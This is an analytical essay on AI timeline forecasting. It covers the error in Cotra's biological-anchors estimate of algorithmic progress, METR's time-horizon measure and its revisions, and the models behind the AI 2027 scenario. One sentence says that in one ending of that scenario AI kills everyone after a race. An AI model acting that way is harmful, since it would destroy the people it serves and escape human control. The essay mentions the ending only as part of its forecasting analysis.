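For the supply side, Cotra needed the growth of spending, the fall in the price of computation, and algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compares her numbers with those implied by superforecasters' answers in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament:

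| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double, from the mid-2020s | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Cotra assumed that each trend would eventually level off. She capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP, partly by comparison with the Manhattan and Apollo projects, and allowed the price of computation to fall by another factor of a million. She told Filan that she had "basically nothing to go on" for the limits of algorithmic progress. The resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

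Replacing Cotra's numbers with the superforecasters' moved the median to about 2090. Some of the difference comes from the questions. For instance, the tournament asked about the retail price of chips, but large companies pay less. The superforecasters also expected spending to grow far more slowly than Cotra did, and her forecast was much closer. GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, according to an Epoch AI figure cited in a 2025 discussion of a later model.

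Algorithmic progress was the only input on which the superforecasters expected faster change than Cotra did.

### Where the estimate of algorithmic progress came from

Cotra wrote in the report that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main component. Her estimate came mainly from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI, who studied image classifiers, programs that label what a photograph shows. They rebuilt six leading classifiers released from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the best of 2012, on a standard test called ImageNet. The 2019 classifier needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the required computation had halved about every 16 months.

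They also reported that commercial software for a class of optimisation problems had halved its solving time about every 13 months for two decades. The only other systematic study Cotra knew of was *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) by Katja Grace, who later ran the surveys of AI researchers. Cotra did not examine it in detail, because most of it predated modern AI and its results were hard to convert into the form she needed. Instead she relied on Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher familiar with the results, who believed they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

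One of the three supply trends was based on six image classifiers and one colleague's summary of an older study. Cotra then lengthened the halving times because researchers can aim directly at a narrow test like ImageNet but cannot yet aim at transformative AI, so progress towards it would have to come as a side effect of other work. It might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this step and that some readers would prefer to adjust in the other direction.

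Those readers would have been right. Alexander puts Cotra's final rate at about 30% a year, so the same computation would achieve 1.3 times as much each year, while Epoch AI's later figure is 3.0 times. He explains that matching AlexNet had become an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the available savings, while the most advanced AI still had plenty of room for improvement. The narrow test understated progress, which Cotra had expected it to exaggerate.

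About 30% of the shortfall came from Cotra's adjustment and about 70% from using image classifiers as the guide. A halving every 16 months is a factor of 1.68 a year, so even the unadjusted figure would have been far below 3.0. Because growth compounds, these shares are based on the base-10 logarithms of the annual factors, which are 0.11 for 1.3, 0.23 for 1.68 and 0.48 for 3.0.

Better evidence arrived quickly. Hadshar cites a December 2022 estimate by Epoch that the halving time was only nine months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three later estimates for language models, with halving times of six to eight months, though one is a guess by Dario Amodei.

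The corrected figure of 3.0 is still in dispute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to match an existing level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about 60 a year. That may be a different quantity, since copying a known result can be much easier than reaching it first. But if estimates can still differ by a factor of twenty, 3.0 should not be treated as the true value that Cotra missed.

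### What the error cost

A simplified calculation shows how much the date depends on this input. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Suppose that transformative AI would have needed 10³⁵ with the same methods, which is near the middle of Cotra's range. "Effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by gains in how efficiently AI uses it, then has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. If it grows by a factor g each year, this takes

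12 / log₁₀ g years.

Alexander reports that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, while Epoch's later data gave 10.7. Closing the compute gap takes 21.6 years at the first rate and 11.7 at the second. Correcting only algorithmic progress, from 1.3 to 3.0 times a year, raises yearly growth from 3.6 to 3.6 × 3.0 / 1.3 ≈ 8.3 and shortens the time to about 13 years, which accounts for more than eight of the ten years' difference.

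This illustration is simpler than the full model, which uses a wide probability distribution for the amount of computation needed and has growth slowing over the decades.

The figure of 3.6 is also open to question. Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.1 to 2.6. In Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), the corresponding figure for a 2023 model by Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson is 2.5, against a recent actual rate of about 12. Something near 3.6 is more plausible for the early 2020s, because Cotra expected a rapid rise in spending up to 2025. The conclusion is much the same with either pair of figures:

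| Inputs | Wait, using Alexander's growth rates | Wait, using Crox's growth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.6 years | 30.2 years |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 13.1 years | 15.8 years |
| All growth corrected | 11.7 years | 11.1 years |

The original wait in the last column, counted from 2020, ends in 2050, which matches Cotra's published median. The match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out so much.

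A sensitivity analysis could have revealed this problem in advance. In 2021, Filan asked Cotra what would happen if there were no algorithmic progress. She changed the spreadsheet while they talked, and the chance of transformative AI by 2036 fell from about 20% to 12%. They tested only slower progress, but the real error was in the opposite direction and about three times as large on a logarithmic scale. Going from a yearly factor of 1.3 to no progress changes the base-10 logarithm by 0.11, while going from 1.3 to 3.0 changes it by 0.36.

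### Criticisms and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejected the whole method in 2021. He didn't believe that the amount of computation used by the brain or by evolution was any guide to how much an AI would need, because a new kind of algorithm could completely change that amount. He also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so he expected transformative AI sooner than Cotra did.

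Cotra told Filan that writers in the tradition of Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil had compared computers with brains since the 1990s and tended to predict that AGI would arrive between 2010 and 2030. She thought their dates were too early because they had counted the computation needed to run a program as powerful as the brain but left out the computation needed to find one.

She answered that her model looked for an amount of computation that should be enough without new algorithms, so a breakthrough could make transformative AI come sooner but wouldn't be necessary. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, defended the model along similar lines in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that critics had pointed out to him but still found the method useful.

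The model has held up well so far as a rough upper limit, but defending it that way fits poorly with how Cotra presented the result. She published a median and told Filan that it was the output she was most confident in.

Alexander thinks events have partly vindicated both sides. AI has improved mostly through more computation and steadily better use of it, as Cotra expected, and no new method has replaced deep learning. But Yudkowsky's conclusion that 2050 was too late also looks right. A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that Alexander had overlooked a change of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind. Around 2024, companies began to train models that reason at length before they answer, which made AI more capable without a matching increase in training computation. Alexander thinks this change was too small to explain the forecast's error.

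The same critic argued that if a procedure produces an anchor as strange as the total computation of ancestral nematodes, readers should distrust its more ordinary results too. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the forecast. This answers the complaint about the average but doesn't show that the remaining anchor is right.

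The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for enough decades, even repeating evolution becomes affordable. Alexander answers that every forecast has background assumptions, and that working out a date from this one was still useful. He also notes that AI now seems likely to reach the goal before Moore's law runs out.

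Nostalgebraist added, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. Of the early criticisms, this came closest to identifying what went wrong. He praised Cotra for admitting how little time she had spent on the forecast, but complained that "she spent time on the wrong things".

Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research reviewed the model about two years after its release. He correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, though he had more data than she did. He also noticed that she used a probability distribution for the computation needed but single values for the price of computation and algorithmic progress, which made the forecast too confident.

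An error in the growth rate matters, even though the anchors cover a huge range, because it compounds. After ten years, effective compute that grows 10.7-fold a year is about 54,000 times larger than if it had grown 3.6-fold a year, since (10.7 / 3.6)¹⁰ ≈ 54,000. That is nearly five orders of magnitude, almost the whole distance between the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors. Cotra treated that distance as a central uncertainty but the growth rate as known.

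Nobody can score the forecast itself yet. Alexander calls it twenty years too late because most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but those forecasts could also be wrong. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) restates her original probability of transformative AI by 2036 as roughly 15%. If it arrives by then, her Brier score for that question will be (0.15 − 1)² = 0.72, and someone who said 40% will score 0.36. If it doesn't, she will score 0.02 and the other forecaster 0.16. People can already judge her inputs, and her record on those is mixed. She was fairly close on spending and chip prices and badly wrong on algorithmic progress.

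### One bad input, or pressure to be respectable

Alexander concludes that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project". A reader commented on his article that social pressure might instead have more or less settled the answer in advance, because a date in the 2050s sounded serious and one in the 2030s would have sounded absurd. On this view, a better estimate of algorithmic progress would not have helped, because Cotra would have adjusted something else, without intending to deceive, until the date looked reasonable again.

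The reader's main evidence was Cotra's August 2022 update, which moved her median from 2050 to 2040. She attributed the change largely to further thought and conversation rather than to events in the world, and none of the roughly five reasons she listed was simply that algorithms were improving faster. The model was evidently flexible enough to produce an earlier date, and her views had moved in the same direction as opinion around her.

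Alexander replied that he had become less inclined to believe this after looking at the details. He said Hernandez and Brown had produced practically the only suitable study, so Cotra could not have chosen a more convenient one. He also argued that even if she had adjusted their figure upwards, the date would still have been much too late. The simplified calculation gives him some support, since using the paper's own rate of 1.68 a year reduces the wait from 21.6 years to 18, still well above 13.

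Cotra's forecast also depended on judgments about things other than algorithmic progress. She estimated that her economic reasoning and her expectation of gradual progress had added five to ten years to it. Many economists would accept both arguments, but they made an early date less likely before she had looked at any technical evidence. An unconscious preference for a moderate answer could most easily have influenced the forecast at that stage.

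In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky wrote that Open Philanthropy and the circles around it had reached their timelines by invalid reasoning, promoted them in public and let them control funding. In the discussion that followed, he blamed Open Philanthropy more than Cotra, because it had chosen who would study the question and what to reward.

Several people with knowledge of the organisation disagreed. One wrote in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that most of its AI safety grants had targeted scenarios with shorter timelines or higher risk than Yudkowsky attributed to the organisation. Another, who had worked on Davidson's model, recalled that a spreadsheet version existed by December 2021. That model implied earlier dates than Cotra's. Davidson had therefore reached his conclusions well before ChatGPT made short timelines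 respectable, though he published them two months after its release.

Others pointed out that forecasters with no connection to Open Philanthropy had done worse, including the tournament's superforecasters when they predicted the cost of training runs. If pressure to sound moderate influenced the forecasts, it affected far more people than Open Philanthropy's staff.

The evidence doesn't settle whether pressure influenced the estimate. The weak source is well documented, and it is enough to explain most of the delay in the simplified calculation. Pressure would leave few traces, and people who sincerely held the same cautious assumptions would have produced the same numbers. Even if there was no pressure, it is concerning that the estimate passed an internal review before the report's release.

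### How the estimate spread

In her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra described the numbers as "very much in flux", warned of possible errors and asked readers not to share the main graphs on social media. She later told Filan that she left the report as a draft partly because she was tired of it. Some colleagues also worried that a polished version would encourage investment in more powerful AI.

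It became a standard reference anyway. One early reader commented that all discussion of AI timelines should begin with it, and that other forecasts should be variations on it. Karnofsky, in an article also titled *Forecasting Transformative AI*, wrote that he found it the most informative forecast, with some caveats. More than a hundred later posts and comments on two forums link to Cotra's announcement.

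Cotra's model gives a date at which training becomes affordable. Davidson's 2023 model, its direct successor, adds the feedback from AI that can do part of the work, which would probably speed up research before that date. According to the summary on Open Philanthropy's website, his best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. His model simulates how partly automated research and rising investment would help close that gap. Epoch AI programmed the model and ran the simulations, as it explains in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

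The new model gave a date in the early 2040s, about ten years before Cotra's. Both models came from the same organisation and used the same framework, so their rough agreement was not independent confirmation, though a reader might have taken it that way. Both also greatly underestimated the growth of effective compute.

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's growth figures. But in Crox's recalculation, faster growth alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To reach about 2030, Crox also had to assume that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. That assumption cut the effective compute needed for full automation from about 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² operations. By itself, it moved the date to 2032, a bigger shift than the corrected growth rates produced.

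Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data, though he found the results fairly robust to other values. The recalculation replaced one weak input with measurements but added another that rests on judgment, so its agreement with current opinion is not strong evidence that the estimate of algorithmic progress was the only error in Cotra's framework.

By 2022 some people in the field had begun to worry that everyone was relying on so few sources. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022) warned that people were treating one another's dates as independent evidence when they might all come from the same ten or so people. Its author helped organise a survey that asked readers to name the three people or sources they relied on most for their views of AI timelines.

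The 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong who answered in October 2022 most often named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Karnofsky, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for expecting AGI early, came next.

Anyone could take the survey, so it may not represent even the users of those forums. Respondents gave only a ranking, so someone who named Cotra first may still have given her view little weight. Even so, the leading names were closely connected. Karnofsky had publicised Cotra's model, and Christiano had supplied part of its estimate of algorithmic progress. A respondent who relied on all three would have counted much of the same evidence three times.

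The respondents who named themselves were not necessarily independent either. Some may have been reluctant to admit that they had no view of their own. The post announcing the survey also gave examples of how to be open about one's sources. In one, the speaker had spent half an hour putting personal estimates into Cotra's model and got a median of 2030.

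## METR's time horizon as an input to many forecasts

Since 2025, many forecasters have started from the "time horizon" measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a set success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The AI itself typically takes several times less. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

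Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They wanted a scale for comparing very weak and very strong AI systems, because most benchmarks are too hard for the weak ones and soon too easy for the strong ones.

### From test results to a time horizon

The first version used 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software. Sixty-six of them, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a person less than a minute. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours. For example, writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. The other seven are machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each.

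Each AI attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve to its results,

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β],

where p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in human time. The fit supplies the two other numbers, h and β. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for p = 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon,

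h × (1/4)^(1/β).

If β is 1, an AI with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes has an 80% horizon of about 27 minutes and a 99% horizon of about one minute. In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

The 50% success rate that defines a model's time horizon is an average over tasks of that length, and the model's chance of completing any one of them can be much higher or lower. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

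Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons against the models' release dates. In the current version of the paper, the 50% horizon rises from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, which means the horizon doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate. But o3 was well above the line, a hint that progress had sped up since 2024.

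### The people behind the task lengths

METR's time horizon relies on experts for the lengths of its tasks. METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they could. These professionals had about five years of experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

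On tasks longer than a minute, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the typical number of attempts at about four per task. Because failed attempts are excluded, a task's length may depend on two or three people.

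METR had no record of how long people took on 21 of its original tasks, so its researchers estimated the times. Nguyen and Fithian count expert estimates for 29% of the tasks in the larger set that METR has used since January 2026.

How long a task takes depends on who does it. When METR tested a few tasks from its own software projects, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor two hours might therefore take a maintainer between seven and 24 minutes. The AI systems' success rates matched what the contractors' times predicted, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

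### From a doubling time to a date

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to transform software work once its 50% horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year. Starting from one hour, this takes

log₂ 2,000 ≈ 11 doublings.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour. Eleven doublings would bring that to about 2,000 hours. At seven months per doubling, this would take about 77 months, until mid-2031, and at four months per doubling, about 44 months, until autumn 2028.

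An error in the horizon itself matters much less. If all the human times were double what they should be, the AI's true starting horizon would be half an hour, and reaching the target would take one more doubling, or four to seven months. Multiplying every length by the same number moves the line up or down without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any single horizon because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks similarly shifts all the models' horizons in the same direction.

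Choosing the target also requires judgment. Kwa and colleagues used one working month, or 167 hours, partly because new employees become useful after about that long. Raising the target from 167 to 2,000 hours delays the forecast date by 25 months at the slower rate and 14 at the faster. Their central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide, though the faster trend since 2024 pointed to 2027. The interval leaves out what they considered the two largest uncertainties, whether the trend will change and whether it applies to real work.

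### Version 1.1

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, enlarged the set to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It made the removals and revisions mostly because tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old figures for the earliest models. For models released since 2023, the estimate fell from 165 days to 131.

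METR attributes this change mainly to the tasks. On the new task set, two versions of GPT-4 had horizons 35% and 57% shorter than before, while GPT-5's was 55% longer, so the trend between them became steeper. Extending the post-2023 trend to a horizon of 2,000 hours gives a date about ten months earlier with the new estimates than with the old ones, although the AI systems had not changed.

The choice of period matters even more. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in version 1.1. Extending the trend from there gives these dates:

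| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Wait for 2,000 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 4.6 years | mid-2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 3.1 years | end of 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 2.1 years | end of 2027 |

All three rows use METR's figures. A forecaster who thinks the recent speed-up will last gets a date two and a half years earlier than one who relies on the long-run average, and the data don't show which of them is right.

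METR also increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty about Opus 4.5's horizon, which METR put between 170 and 729 minutes. But people had timed only five of the 31 tasks, one fewer than before. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, and tasks this long matter most for measuring the newest models.

If the estimates were wrong only for long tasks, the slope would change. For example, if an AI's horizon grows from one hour to 16 in a year, it has doubled four times, or once every three months. At that rate, it would reach 2,000 hours in another 21 months. But if the 16-hour tasks really take eight hours, the horizon has doubled only three times, or once every four months, and would take another 32 months to reach 2,000 hours.

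Estimated task lengths may already have distorted one trend. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems for which engineers had estimated the completion times. Time horizons doubled about every 70 days on these problems, about half the 143 days that METR's own tasks gave for 2024 models. Kwa and colleagues suspect the engineers underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which would have made the weaker models' horizons too short and made growth look too fast.

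### The upper end of the range

By February 2026 the new tasks were becoming too easy, and METR's progress report that month described the set as "nearly saturated". To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks on which the AI often fails. When few remain, the estimate depends heavily on those tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) said it had mistakenly included an extra penalty when fitting the curves. Removing it shortened recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

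In May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its time horizon measurements and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A target of 2,000 hours is 125 times that limit. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR had already warned against speculating about horizons of months or years. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts for months involves other people, so it is unclear what a three-year horizon would mean.

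The latest version, which has much longer tasks, came out on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a report by The Information, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from 40 hours to 2,000 hours in about 20 months, or fewer than six doublings.

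The new version also includes open-ended tasks, on which AI did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI on mathematics and code by rewarding correct answers, but this kind of training is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

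### Tidy problems and real work

Critics have long objected that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues tested this by rating the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. AI did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but it improved at a similar pace on both. METR has since found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons themselves are very different. METR defends the growth rate, but it accepts that its horizons don't carry over directly to real jobs and that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

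*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes the growth rate as well. Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

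These ratios probably exaggerate the problem with METR's measurements. The extrapolated horizons are converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than measured directly. Naam also discusses the objection that some real assignments may be impossible. If a fifth of them were, no AI could reach 80% success at any task length. METR makes the same point about its own tests, where every model's 99% horizon would be zero if faulty tasks capped scores at 98%. Finally, if OpenAI's human times assume employees who know the project well, the 5-to-18-fold difference between contractors' and maintainers' times could explain much of a 33-fold gap.

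None of this explains the slow growth that Naam reports, because a constant difference in human times would not affect the growth rate. Four months at one company is a short period, but it provides evidence about real work, which METR's tests can only approximate. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a small test in which six leading models tried tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

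Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem, which concerns the scale itself. They estimated how hard each task is for AI and compared this with how long it takes humans. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

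This could have made progress look too fast while models were crossing that range, between GPT-4 in 2023 and the models of early 2025. It doesn't explain the growth that followed. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the horizon in version 1.1 rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, doubling about every 3.7 months. Nguyen and Fithian find that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take on tasks of these lengths. This comparison uses only two models, and both horizons are uncertain, but the uneven scale probably didn't cause the recent speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

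### Forecasts that share the measurement

Forecasters now commonly start from METR's data when they predict dates. The AI Futures Project extends the time-horizon trend to estimate when AI will be able to do a software engineer's job, and a METR researcher has built a simpler version of its model, according to METR's progress report. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) used METR's figures to revise his expectations. He had thought that AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, which would have signaled very fast progress. Instead, he found that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer run.

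The LEAP panel's forecasts of the 80% horizon also started from a METR figure. A more theoretical paper, *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), reinterprets METR's results as a half-life, as if an AI had a constant chance of going wrong in each minute of a task.

The forecasts share data, and several of the forecasters who might have supplied an independent view also helped to shape the measurement. Kwa and colleagues thank Cotra, Karnofsky, Greenblatt and AI 2027 co-author Lifland for comments on drafts of the paper. They also trace the idea of measuring AI in human time to a 2023 essay by Richard Ngo, and note similar concepts in the 2020 reports by Carlsmith and Cotra. This overlap is normal in a small field, and reviewers can catch mistakes.

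Imagine three forecasters who all start from the same METR result, a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. They expect AGI at different points:

| Expects AGI when | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| The 50% horizon reaches 167 hours | 30 months | 52 months |
| The 80% horizon reaches 167 hours | 38 months | 66 months |
| The 50% horizon reaches 2,000 hours | 44 months | 77 months |

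If all three forecasts assume a doubling time of four months, their dates are only 14 months apart, and a reader might take this agreement as confirmation from three methods. If the doubling time is actually seven months, each forecast is between 22 and 33 months too early by its own standard, and averaging them would leave an error of about 28 months.

Errors also arise when others repeat METR's figure. Faisal and Newsroom America both write that METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling about every four months, but the first estimate was seven months. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress. A forecaster who added it would not gain a fully separate source, because METR produced both estimates.

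### What outsiders can check

A shared measurement has an advantage over a private guess because everyone who relies on it has a reason to look for mistakes. METR publishes its analysis code and much of its data. Two outsiders, Nguyen and Fithian, used them to rerun the calculation for 26 AI systems and tested different curves by how well they predicted results left out of the fit. A version in which all the AI systems share one slope did better than METR's standard method on nearly every test. METR had already tried that version, and Nguyen and Fithian improved on it. Nobody put comparable effort into checking the estimate of algorithmic progress in Cotra's model before people began to rely on it.

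ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how the results would change if the human completion times, which METR's analysis treats as exact, were wrong. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would lengthen them by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon is 1.2 doublings, which moves a forecast by five to eight months. This is good evidence that ordinary uncertainty about the human times does not invalidate the forecast dates.

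These checks still reuse METR's tasks and most of its human times. They can reveal a poor curve or a fragile calculation, but not how the results would change with different tasks. In version 1.1, a partly new set of tasks shortened the post-2023 doubling time by a fifth. ErnestScribbler also identifies a possible bias that can't be tested with the public data alone. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

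## The AI 2027 scenario and its authors' later revisions

The best-known forecast based on METR's time horizon, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), came out about two weeks after the measure itself. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. In March 2027 OpenBrain develops an AI that codes better than any of its engineers. This AI speeds up research so much that by the end of the year the company has superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work. In one of the story's two endings, companies and countries race ahead and AI kills everyone. In the other, a slowdown lets people keep control.

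AI 2027 has five authors, including Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and Lifland, a top-ranked forecaster. Alexander, who had graded the AI Impacts surveys, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team wrote the story one period at a time, then threw it away and started again. They drew on expert judgment informally, through about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

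### Extending the time horizon

A supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), supported the date with two models that estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". It defined this as an AI that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and that needs so little computing power that the company could run 30 copies for every human engineer on 5% of its total. FutureSearch, a company of professional forecasters, is the supplement's third author.

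The simpler model extends METR's trend. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon, which was 15 minutes, and calculates how many times that must double to reach the horizon of a superhuman coder. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about one and a half working months, or 250 hours. Lifland chose ten working years, or 20,000 hours, partly because METR's tasks are easier than real work of the same length. Jurkovic's target is 10 doublings away, and Lifland's is just over 16.

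Both forecasters used a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run trend and the faster one since 2024. They also had to judge whether it would change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay the same and a 10% chance that it would lengthen. He gave the other 45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, then n doublings take

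T × [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] / a months.

With T = 4.5 and a = 0.1, the waits from March 2025 are:

| Growth | Jurkovic's target (250 hours) | Lifland's target (20,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months | 37 months |

The two targets differ by a factor of 80. The higher one would be reached 28 months after the lower one if growth is steady, but only about eight months after it if growth accelerates.

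These waits leave out the help that AI gives to AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that AI already made algorithmic progress slightly faster and that a superhuman coder would multiply its speed by 8.5 (Lifland) or 5.5 (Jurkovic), with the speedup growing as AI approached that level. They added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than the public can use. They took the starting horizon and the past doubling times from METR's measurements and relied on their own judgment for nearly everything else.

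### A benchmark and seven gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the second model, which starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems. It first estimates when AI will score 1.5, roughly what the best human could achieve in eight hours. The best score at the time was about 0.6. The model then adds seven "gaps" between such an AI and a superhuman coder, measured in months of progress at the 2024 pace:

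| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

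The first gap relies most on METR's data, which gave the forecasters a measured trend to extend. They roughly agreed on that gap, with FutureSearch the most optimistic. They had little or no such trend for the other six medians, which add up to about 17 months for Jurkovic, 25 for Lifland and 62 for FutureSearch, an almost fourfold difference.

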